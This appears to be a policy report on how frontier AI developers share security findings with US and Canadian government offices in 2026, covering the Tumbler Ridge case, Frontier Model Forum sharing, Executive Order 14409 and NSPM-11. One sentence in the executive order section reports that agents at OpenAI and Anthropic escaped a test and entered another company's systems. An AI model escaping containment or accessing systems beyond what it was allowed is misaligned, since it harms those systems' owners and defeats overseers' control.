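Suppose an engineer on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team finds on a Friday afternoon that an unreleased model can break into a common type of industrial control system. The job descriptions suggest roughly what would happen next.

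1. The engineer and colleagues repeat the test, because a model can succeed once by luck or through a flaw in the exercise.
2. They tell the testing partnerships lead, who brings in the policy, safeguards, legal and communications teams.
3. The lawyers check what the company may hand over under its agreement with CAISI, and whether any law sets a deadline for reporting.
4. The partnerships lead calls CAISI. The cyber policy lead calls ONCD, or the agency responsible for the type of plant at risk.
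5. CAISI asks specialists elsewhere in government, such as the NSA, to judge how serious the finding is.

At OpenAI, the technical teams would usually interpret the result, and the cyber evaluation lead would work out with them how to explain it to the agencies. The Head of Government Cyber Integration would turn it into recommendations for government customers. In either company, the middle step is likely to be the slow one, because several departments have to agree on what they know. None of these advertisements mentions the authority to warn the government first and settle the details afterwards. If the engineer finished the tests at 5 pm on a Friday in San Francisco, it would be 8 pm in Washington, and the call could wait until Monday unless each side had a duty officer.

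O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a clearinghouse to guide the early sharing of discoveries of these capabilities among developers, federal agencies and other companies. A company would then not have to work out which agency needs to know, but somebody inside it would still have to decide whether a discovery was worth reporting.

When a new capability comes with a planned release, the companies have time to brief many officials at once. In April 2026 OpenAI briefed governments on the cyber abilities of its models, and Baker told attendees that the company hoped to share threat intelligence across sectors, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic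 meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). OpenAI held several more briefings with other committees and one with the White House in the same week. These briefings show that both companies can reach senior people on a subject of their choosing, but doing so would probably be harder after an unexpected discovery on a Friday afternoon.

### Tumbler Ridge

In a similar case, OpenAI did not pass on a warning in time, though the warning concerned a ChatGPT user rather than a new capability. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to tell the police, according to a letter to Canadian ministers from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). They decided not to because they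 saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold. Some employees had wanted to alert the police, but the company rebuffed them, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026).

On 11 February, the day after the killings, OpenAI staff met a representative of the provincial government to discuss opening an office in Canada. They had scheduled the meeting weeks before. On 12 February the company asked the province for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and a provincial official put the company in touch with the police. Global News reported that, according to the province, OpenAI had not told any member of government that it might have evidence about the shootings.

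OpenAI had a working contact for its business in the province but had to ask around for one at the police. This probably made little difference, since the shooting was already over. The June decision might have mattered, but having a police contact would not have changed it, because the reviewers had decided not to call anyone. The bigger problem was the company's threshold for calling the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account to the police if it found it today.

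The ministers also asked OpenAI for direct points of contact with Canadian police, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed in the meeting, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. CJDC-TV's *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* reports that David Eby, the province's premier, called OpenAI's earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake" but credited the company with coming forward afterwards and not trying to cover it up.

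### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers also have a channel among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded association that started in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. From the start, its mandate included secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to do this among themselves. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

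- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, and who is behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Antitrust law was one concern, since competitors who exchange information about unreleased products can look as though they are coordinating. The Forum therefore kept the scope narrow and restricted what a recipient may do with the information. For example, a company that learns of a rival's jailbreak may use that information to improve its own safeguards, evaluations or incident plans, but only for safety and security.

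The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. This partly answers the Future of Life Institute, which had found it unclear how members were carrying out the agreement. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many items the members shared or whether one company supplied most of them.

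The agreement does not yet connect the companies to officials. The Frontier Model Forum said in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, that it was still exploring appropriate sharing with government partners. It also listed nine permitted uses for shared information, and telling a government is not one of them. If Anthropic learned through the Forum that a Google model had a dangerous ability, it could strengthen its own defences but, going by that list, could not brief the NSA. Google could presumably still report its own discovery.

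That brief also distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report, and that reporting deadlines should leave time for analysis. Both recommendations would benefit the Forum's members, who would file fewer reports and have more time to prepare them, but the first is still a fair point.

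Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he urged policymakers to strengthen these channels instead of building new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to an agency.

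OpenAI announced in March 2026 that the Pentagon would convene a working group of leaders from frontier AI developers, cloud providers and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. The group would bring companies and officials together, which the Forum's agreement does not do, though the Pentagon would be a customer of some of the companies taking part.

### The Frontier Security Institute

The Frontier Security Institute, a newer organisation, presents itself as a clearinghouse between frontier developers and the federal government. It is an independently governed affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches large-scale risks from AI. The institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security* describes its plan to collect findings from several developers, remove the names and turn the result into something officials can use.

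The institute has three other lines of work. It is designing tests of frontier models for the Pentagon with Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services, and a week-long course for federal policymakers with George Mason University. It is also researching how AI affects deterrence between nuclear powers.

The institute's case is that developers cannot share findings directly without risking antitrust trouble, that they are reluctant to speak publicly about a competitor's capabilities or about threats that their own systems reveal, and that the government lacks the technical depth and speed to keep up. The first claim is overstated, and Frontier Security Institute's *Frequently asked questions* overstates it further by referring to "labs that cannot legally share with one another". Six labs had been sharing under the Forum's agreement since March 2025. However, Meserole's request for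 clearer antitrust guidance suggests that the law does make companies cautious, and the agreement leaves out xAI and the government.

The second gap is the more convincing reason for an intermediary. A company might tell the government about a weakness common to several models if nobody could trace the report back to the company. But an official who receives an anonymous finding cannot call the engineer who made it. A clearinghouse could solve this by passing questions back and forth, though, like any hub, it would add delay.

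It is hard to judge how much of this the institute has done, because nearly everything known about it comes from its own website. The site lists Scale AI and George Mason University as partners but no frontier developer as a contributor of findings. The clearinghouse has a staff and an office in Washington, but it remains a proposal until a frontier developer takes part.

### Selling, lobbying and changing sides

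A company that both warns the government about AI and sells AI to it has a reason to slant the warning. Job descriptions show that the two tasks overlap. Anthropic expected its contact for European security agencies to work closely with the public-sector sales team and support its commercial efforts. OpenAI placed its Head of Government Cyber Integration inside OpenAI for Government. That person supports sensitive testing with the NSA, CISA and CAISI, and also advises on how to "sequence government cyber opportunities". If that person told an NSA official that a model was safe enough for classified networks, the assurance would come from the department that delivers the model.

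OpenAI for Government has a "significant role" in judging which high-risk national security uses the company should accept, according to OpenAI's *Human Rights Responsible Deployment Lead, National Security*. Whoever holds that job is meant to set clear criteria for such decisions, which should help. The unit's customers also get "advance information" about what OpenAI is working on, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal* reported. A security agency would want much the same information even if it bought nothing.

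Some posts keep the roles separate. The cyber evaluation lead works in Global Affairs, while OpenAI's *Federal Account Director, National Security* belongs to the government sales team. An official can reasonably ask which team a caller works for.

Lobbying is harder to separate from liaison because both involve giving officials information. Anthropic requires its cyber contact to have a record of "effective, information-rich advocacy" with regulators and congressional committees. The classified House briefings covered risks to critical infrastructure and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Developers have good information about the copying and would gain from a crackdown on it. Committee staff need that information, but they would be wise to get some of it from sources outside the companies that sell models.

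In Canada the overlap drew open criticism. Schneier on Security noted that OpenAI's top lobbyist in the region had met officials, including the AI minister, while the company was seeking a share of C$2 billion in public computing investment, and that the company had kept quiet about the flagged account. The criticism is part of an argument for publicly owned AI. The dates give little support to the idea that OpenAI kept silent to protect a deal, since its decision not to call the police came eight months before the meeting about a Canadian office. It is not publicly known whether the staff at that meeting knew about the account.

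People also move between government and the companies. Baker and Mulligan came to OpenAI from the Pentagon. Joel Meyer, who runs Anthropic's federal civilian business, was a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security (CSET's *Joel Meyer*). CAISI's first director went to Anthropic. Collin Burns moved from Anthropic to CAISI, but his brief time as its director ended because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

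Former officials know how an agency works and whom to call in it, which is most of what a liaison needs to know. The risk is that a serving official who might want such a job will go easy on the company. There is no public evidence that anyone at CAISI did so, and its testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which is some evidence that they did not. Burns's removal shows a different risk, that the government will struggle to find people who understand frontier models if any past tie to a developer disqualifies a candidate.

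Some members of Anthropic's council have these conflicts. When the council started, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken were also serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Another member, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board (Anthropic). Anthropic announced these roles publicly, but people reading the commission's or the think tank's work on AI would have to know to look for them.

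### The companies' reply

Anthropic sees government work as part of its mission because it believes democracies should lead in powerful AI and need to understand its security risks. When it announced the council, it listed its $200 million Pentagon agreement alongside its voluntary safety testing with CAISI and UK AISI. A spokesperson told Axios that the House briefing was part of "ongoing engagement" with congressional staff. This approach has some merit, because an engineer who helps an agency use a model learns what worries the agency's staff, and a company that kept its sales and safety staff apart might give officials worse answers.

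The Frontier Model Forum replies that it has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures because the Forum needs to remain a credible source. He then asked Congress to favour existing channels and clarify antitrust law, a request many people would call mild advocacy.

OpenAI has given the longest answer, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company said that elected governments should make the rules and that a stronger, permanent CAISI should be the main federal institution for frontier safety. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, and AI researchers could work temporarily in government. OpenAI is thus asking for a better-informed government counterpart, but CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, not block its release. If CAISI missed a deadline for lack of staff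 or equipment, the developer could release the model anyway.

The following month, OpenAI published principles for this work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), after consulting employees and David Kris, an outside national security lawyer. The company ruled out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It also started a programme, described in its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), to help oversight bodies understand government use of AI.

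The principles deal mainly with what governments may do with the models, and much less with whether the people who sell a model should also be the ones to warn about it. OpenAI promises a set process for reviewing proposed uses, with decisions that build up into "case law" over time. It will share those precedents with its own staff, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but has not promised to publish them. To find out whether the company had ever turned down a sale because of a safety concern, an official or a member of Congress would have to ask its liaison.

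## Spring 2026: several Washington offices deal with the companies at once

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and officials well outside CAISI soon wanted to talk to the company. Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% still had no patch, according to a letter from 35 members of the House of Representatives (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Anthropic released the model only to a small group of security researchers and technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

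CAISI, the industry's designated contact for testing, could measure what such a model could do. Its designation didn't cover the other questions the government had to consider: which defenders should get the model first, how to tell software makers about thousands of flaws without helping attackers, and how to get patches to banks and power companies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks in April to discuss the danger, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. On 15 April Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that his office, ONCD, was in touch with AI companies (Nextgov/FCW, *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was due to meet Anthropic's Dario Amodei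 on 17 April (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Bessent and Cairncross also met Amodei at the White House that month. Anthropic now had three senior contacts in Washington, none of them in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

### Eleven questions from ONCD

On 23 April Jennifer Belair, an assistant national cyber director, emailed technology companies 11 questions and asked for answers by 1 May, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which obtained the email. Some questions were easy, such as whether a company used AI to detect attacks. To answer others, a company would have to list the networks, hardware and software it could not operate without, or describe what would happen if its most critical systems were compromised.

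On 28 April ONCD officials met about 30 industry representatives, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Politico's *White House presses tech companies for support on AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the office held another meeting that week for technology trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local government.

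Several companies found the questions vague. One was "What is the most effective role for the government?" That was reasonable to ask before building a new channel, and Mitch and colleagues had recommended finding out what companies needed first. The more intrusive questions were a bigger problem. Two of Politico's sources said that some representatives did not want to disclose their internal security practices without a clear justification. A company that hands over a list of its critical systems will want to know which agencies can read it and what they may use it for. ONCD could have set rules on both before sending the questions.

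Over the following weeks ONCD met OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, separately and together, about a planned executive order. The companies gave feedback and told the office which wording they could not accept, according to TechCentral.ie. ONCD was therefore negotiating new rules with the companies while also asking them about their weaknesses, which gave them another reason to be careful about what they disclosed.

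On 7 and 8 May, Anthropic held its own briefings for federal agencies' chief information officers on how to defend their systems against models like Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Trump had banned agencies from using Anthropic's software in February, but their security staff still needed to know what it could do.

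### Bessent and Cairncross

Cairncross led the administration's contact with industry, but four serving officials and five industry representatives told Politico that he was moving too slowly or lacked the expertise (*National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort*, 2026). He had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and head of a foreign aid agency, and had little experience of cybersecurity. At some of the meetings with industry, he gave a short introduction and left his chief of staff, who had no technical background either, to run the rest. Three officials said that other agencies objected so strongly to his office's first draft of the executive order that it was effectively scrapped.

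All these critics were anonymous, and officials in rival agencies may have wanted more of the work for themselves. A White House spokesperson said that Cairncross was doing "excellent work". Wiles trusted Cairncross and sent the most important cyber business through him, whereas his predecessors Chris Inglis and Harry Coker sometimes struggled for influence in Biden's White House, though each had spent decades on digital security in the intelligence agencies. A company may gain more from a contact who can get a decision from the president's staff than from one who understands its model, as long as someone else in the contact's office understands it.

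That was uncertain, because the office was small. Politico put its staff at roughly three dozen, with only a few working on policy, compared with nearly 100 staff under Biden. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) gives 85, the number in Trump's budget request. Both figures could be right if many of the 85 posts were vacant.

Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI, but he was responsible for the financial system, which runs on software that Mythos might break into. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, had told Bessent he was concerned about the speed of the government's response. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow and that the two men disagreed about the boundary between their jobs.

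The dispute was still going in June, when Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies believed Cairncross lacked urgency. When Amazon had concerns about safety issues at Anthropic, it contacted Bessent, although Cairncross and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, were both holding technical meetings in Washington at the time. Amazon's choice makes sense if it wanted a cabinet member to act, but a report about the safety of a frontier model went first to a department with no team for testing one.

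Frazier attributes the problem to the way Congress designed ONCD in 2021. Lawmakers wanted one person in the White House to coordinate cyber policy but gave the director few powers, so his influence depends on his standing with the president. Frazier suggests modeling the office on the US Trade Representative, whom Congress gave "primary responsibility" for trade policy after years of rivalry with the State Department. He would also give ONCD more control over agencies' cyber spending. Such a law would strengthen ONCD, but a Treasury Secretary close to the president could probably still bypass the office.

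### CISA and the question of whom to tell

A company that knew of a dangerous software flaw would once have called CISA. But by spring 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. It had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer. The president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, although CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

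CISA did not have access to Mythos at first, though other agencies did. Andersen joined ONCD's early calls with the companies but had little influence on the process, one source told Axios. Another said CISA was present in the discussions but not a real participant.

An industry source also said that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source said the remaining staff were experienced but no longer seemed to have the authority to work with industry or coordinate across agencies. This is one person's account, but it fits the confusion over contact points that Mitch and colleagues had found a year earlier, when CISA was in better shape. Even then, some experts doubted that CISA was good at securing critical infrastructure, so restoring its old budget might not have been enough.

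The 35 House members proposed a clearer division of labour in their letter to Cairncross on 13 May. ONCD would bring the agencies and companies together, CISA would lead on vulnerabilities, and CAISI would support the evaluation of models. The Treasury would be consulted on financial matters. They also wanted plans for emergencies such as the theft of a model, and a process for spotting sudden jumps in what models can do, including in biology and AI research. They asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45. Three weeks later, Trump gave the lead on vulnerabilities to the Treasury.

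### The signing Trump cancelled on 21 May

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the executive order the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

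David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had Trump's trust, had called him that morning. A senior White House official said that Sacks told nobody beforehand, including his own staff, and "derailed it" (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). Officials had thought Sacks supported the order. Cairncross was one of three people who had briefed Sacks on the draft, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

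The call may not have been the only cause. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied stopping the order (The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026)). Several chief executives could not come at short notice. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

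The companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Industry officials had also pressed for the government to get new models 14 days before release instead of the 90 in the draft, a change that a company could want while still supporting the vetting process.

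Frazier and Rozenshtein object less to the delay than to how it happened. The draft was about as mild as a government response could be, since it was voluntary and dealt mostly with protecting the government's own computers. Agencies and companies had negotiated it for weeks before one former official undid their work in a conversation. Frazier adds that neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew of the president's decision in advance. The companies had spent a month explaining their positions to both men, but neither controlled the result.

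Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without an agreed process, the government would continue to get access to models through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. If a model then caused a serious attack, officials would have to improvise rules under pressure and would probably go too far. Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to provide the stability that the White House could not.

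### Whether a voluntary review would become licensing

Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, and that future administrations would abuse it. He also told Trump that the order would slow the companies down for little benefit, because they were already cooperating. The companies' agreements with CAISI showed that they were cooperating.

A voluntary review could become a licence in practice without any change in the law. Once most developers submit their models, a company that declines looks reckless. Customers may start to ask whether the government has seen a model, and agencies may require a review as a condition of a contract. A later administration that wanted a licensing system would already have the staff, tests and deadlines, and would need only to make the review mandatory. The plan to let officials help choose which companies got a model early gave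 developers and their customers another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept much of this, including that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one and that choosing early users lets officials pick winners and losers. They also doubt whether CAISI had the resources for a 90-day review, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day window would mean six reviews under way at any time, a 30-day window about two, and the 14-day window that industry wanted about one.

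Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Dropping the voluntary scheme did not end that demand, and might have strengthened it when the next alarming model appeared.

The events of June support Frazier and Rozenshtein more than Sacks. Ten days after Trump signed a weaker version of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. The government already had this power under existing law, so it did not need a voluntary review to stop a release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies, which had to deal with personalities as much as with rules. Still, Sacks was right to doubt how voluntary a review can be, because a developer that has just seen the government make a competitor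 withdraw two models will hesitate to refuse one.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, this time in private. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and creates a voluntary framework under which developers can show such models to the government early.

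Section 3 assigns the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). The order gives them 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified tests and design the framework. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through Cairncross), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI.

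The NSA director makes the final determination about covered models. He consults Cairncross, the science and technology assistant, CISA and others at the Pentagon, but the order does not require him to consult the Treasury or NIST. The text is unclear about what he determines. On a strict reading, he sets the threshold. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reads the order as giving him the final say, and Cai and colleagues reported that an earlier readout let the NSA decide which systems were covered. Either way, a developer whose staff lack security clearances may not be able to find out how close its model is to being covered, although the agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

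Under section 3(b), a developer can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model it is training will be covered, but the section names no office or officer to contact. Three departments shared the job of designing the framework and finished it in August. For the two months before that, companies had no named contact for these questions.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", down from 90 days in the draft. Partners such as banks or security companies may get a model weeks before the public does, so this differs from 30 days before public release, which is how many summaries describe it. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. Because 30 days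 is a maximum, a developer that gave the government the model only one day before its partners would still comply with the text.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. In May, an industry source had asked whether a company could show a model to an allied country's testers during the American window, according to Axios. The signed text does not cover this, which left ONCD free to ask in September that new models be kept from UK AISI.

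Under section 3(c), "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pushed for this language. But the same sentence was already in the leaked May draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein quote, so it cannot have been added after the cancelled signing. It also applies only to section 3. Elsewhere the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export control.

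Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had won the dispute over the delay but lost the larger one, because Trump signed practically the same document. Besides the shorter window, the main difference the firm found was that consultation with NIST now went through the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which gave him a formal part in the process.

Bessent defended the order at a Senate hearing the next day, according to FedScoop (2026). Anthropic called it "an important step", WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the order largely extends existing industry practice to a wider range of agencies. That gave the companies' liaison staff more agencies to deal with and no new office to coordinate them. The Congressional Research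 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that participating companies might face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

The order has no explicit firewall, though the agencies could have written one into the "appropriate" confidentiality requirements and limits on use that developers can expect when they provide a model. But section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. A developer whose agents had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, would want its lawyers to read section 4 before it called any of the offices in section 3.

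### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Section 2(d) gave Bessent 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with Cairncross, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the work when many organisations scan the same software with AI, so that they do not all find the same flaws. It also checks whether reported flaws are real, decides which are most urgent, and helps distribute the patches. If Mythos and an OpenAI model each produced 1,000 reports, and 400 flaws appeared in both sets, software makers would have 1,600 flaws to deal with instead of 2,000 reports, and would know which to fix first.

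The Treasury is an odd choice to run this. An industry source told Axios that it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had, since CISA and NIST normally led such work. CSIS suggests that the choice reflected the importance of protecting banks, and probably also Bessent's efforts to engage developers. Banks are among the most likely targets and already know the Treasury well, but a water company or a volunteer who maintains open-source software would have had more reason to know CISA.

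The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. It had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerability reports, according to the announcement quoted in Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon were implementing it together (K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026)). The administration had not said which of them would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)). Gold Eagle could coordinate repairs but not order companies to make them.

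A single collection of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for spies, so the lack of detail on data protection is a serious problem. Funding was uncertain too, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because the bottleneck after Mythos was repairing flaws, not finding them.

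### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed a second document on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is mainly about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, including its contact clause for CAISI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum was outdated and burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", though the contact clause had little to do with ideology.

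CAISI remained the industry's primary contact for testing after 5 June, because Lutnick had designated it separately in 2025, and its agreements with the five developers continued. But it had lost the president's backing, and Lutnick cannot tell the NSA or the Energy Department to work through it. The repeal also ended the other agencies' duty to share test results with CAISI, and CAISI's role in warning developers about dangerous findings. Trump addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, and the Commerce Secretary is not among them.

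In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a move from voluntary testing by a civilian standards body to testing inside the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. Horowitz has a good case on military use, and Biden too had left agencies to evaluate the models they bought. For a developer looking for a contact, Nguyen's description is more accurate, because the new memo doesn't mention the civilian office that Biden placed between the companies and the security agencies.

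Section 4(c) offers something in its place. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, acting through the NSA's AI Security Center, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies that want help to protect their technology. The deadline was 3 October. The partnerships may cover:

- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
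- vetting of employees
- research on security that companies cannot do alone
- protection of data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

A particular concern is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of another company's model. The offers of threat intelligence fill a gap in CAISI's designation, which never covered it. They also give companies a reason to come forward, since few could get secret warnings about foreign spies anywhere else.

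The only rule on who speaks to the companies is the last sentence of section 4(c), which requires agencies to "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners when practicable". To deconflict is to prevent clashes, such as two agencies asking the same company for the same model in the same week. The sentence doesn't assign anyone to do the coordinating, and an agency in a hurry can decide that it isn't practicable. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal engagement with AI companies, with no visible place for CISA.

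The memorandum also directs the heads of national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies bars suppliers from disabling or altering, without the government's approval, a system the military depends on. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons including testing and "threat intelligence sharing", but must personally report each one in writing to two senior White House officials within 30 days.

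This is a sensible precaution, because a company that has a contract dispute with the Pentagon may still be the first to see a foreign attack. But the exception depends on the agency whose contract has failed. The text does not forbid officials from accepting a warning from a company that has no contract, though a cautious official might wait until one is signed before returning the company's call.

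### Whom a company would call after 5 June

The two documents and Lutnick's designation, read together, give a developer roughly the following directory for the summer of 2026.

| Matter | Office to call | What was unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing of a new model | CAISI | Other agencies no longer had to share their results with it |
| Whether a model is "covered" | NSA | The order named no office to receive the question |
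| Early access and the choice of trusted partners | Treasury, NSA or CISA | They had until 1 August to design the framework |
| Software flaws that a model has found | The Treasury's clearinghouse | It opened on 14 July, with no named agency in charge of daily work |
| Attempts to steal or copy a model | NSA's AI Security Center | Partnerships were not due until 3 October |
| A crime, such as an intruder in the company's network | FBI | No firewall between help and prosecution |
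| A dangerous ability in biology or chemistry | CAISI, for testing | No office had the job of handling an urgent warning |
| Cyber policy | ONCD | Bessent was also active |
| A government contract | The agency that is buying | Exceptions to a termination needed the agency head's approval |

The row on biology and chemistry shows how much Mythos had narrowed the government's attention. The new framework defines a covered frontier model as one with advanced cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The House members had asked for a process that covered both kinds of risk.

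One discovery can also fall under several rows. Suppose OpenAI finds in late July that an unreleased model can break into software that banks use to make payments. The flaw is a matter for the clearinghouse at the Treasury. Because the model was able to find the flaw, it may count as a covered model, which is a matter for the NSA. OpenAI also has a reason to tell CAISI, because of its testing agreement, and it needs the AI Security Center as well if it suspects that someone has already copied the model. Its liaison would have to give four accounts of the same event, and would probably call Bessent's office first, because the banks would already have called there.

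## Two breakdowns in 2026: Anthropic with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

Anthropic fell out with the US government twice in the first half of 2026, first with the Pentagon over what the armed forces could do with Claude, and then with the Commerce Department over who could use the company's newest models. Both times, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke to cabinet members before the government acted, so the disputes test how much a point of contact can do once the sides want different things.

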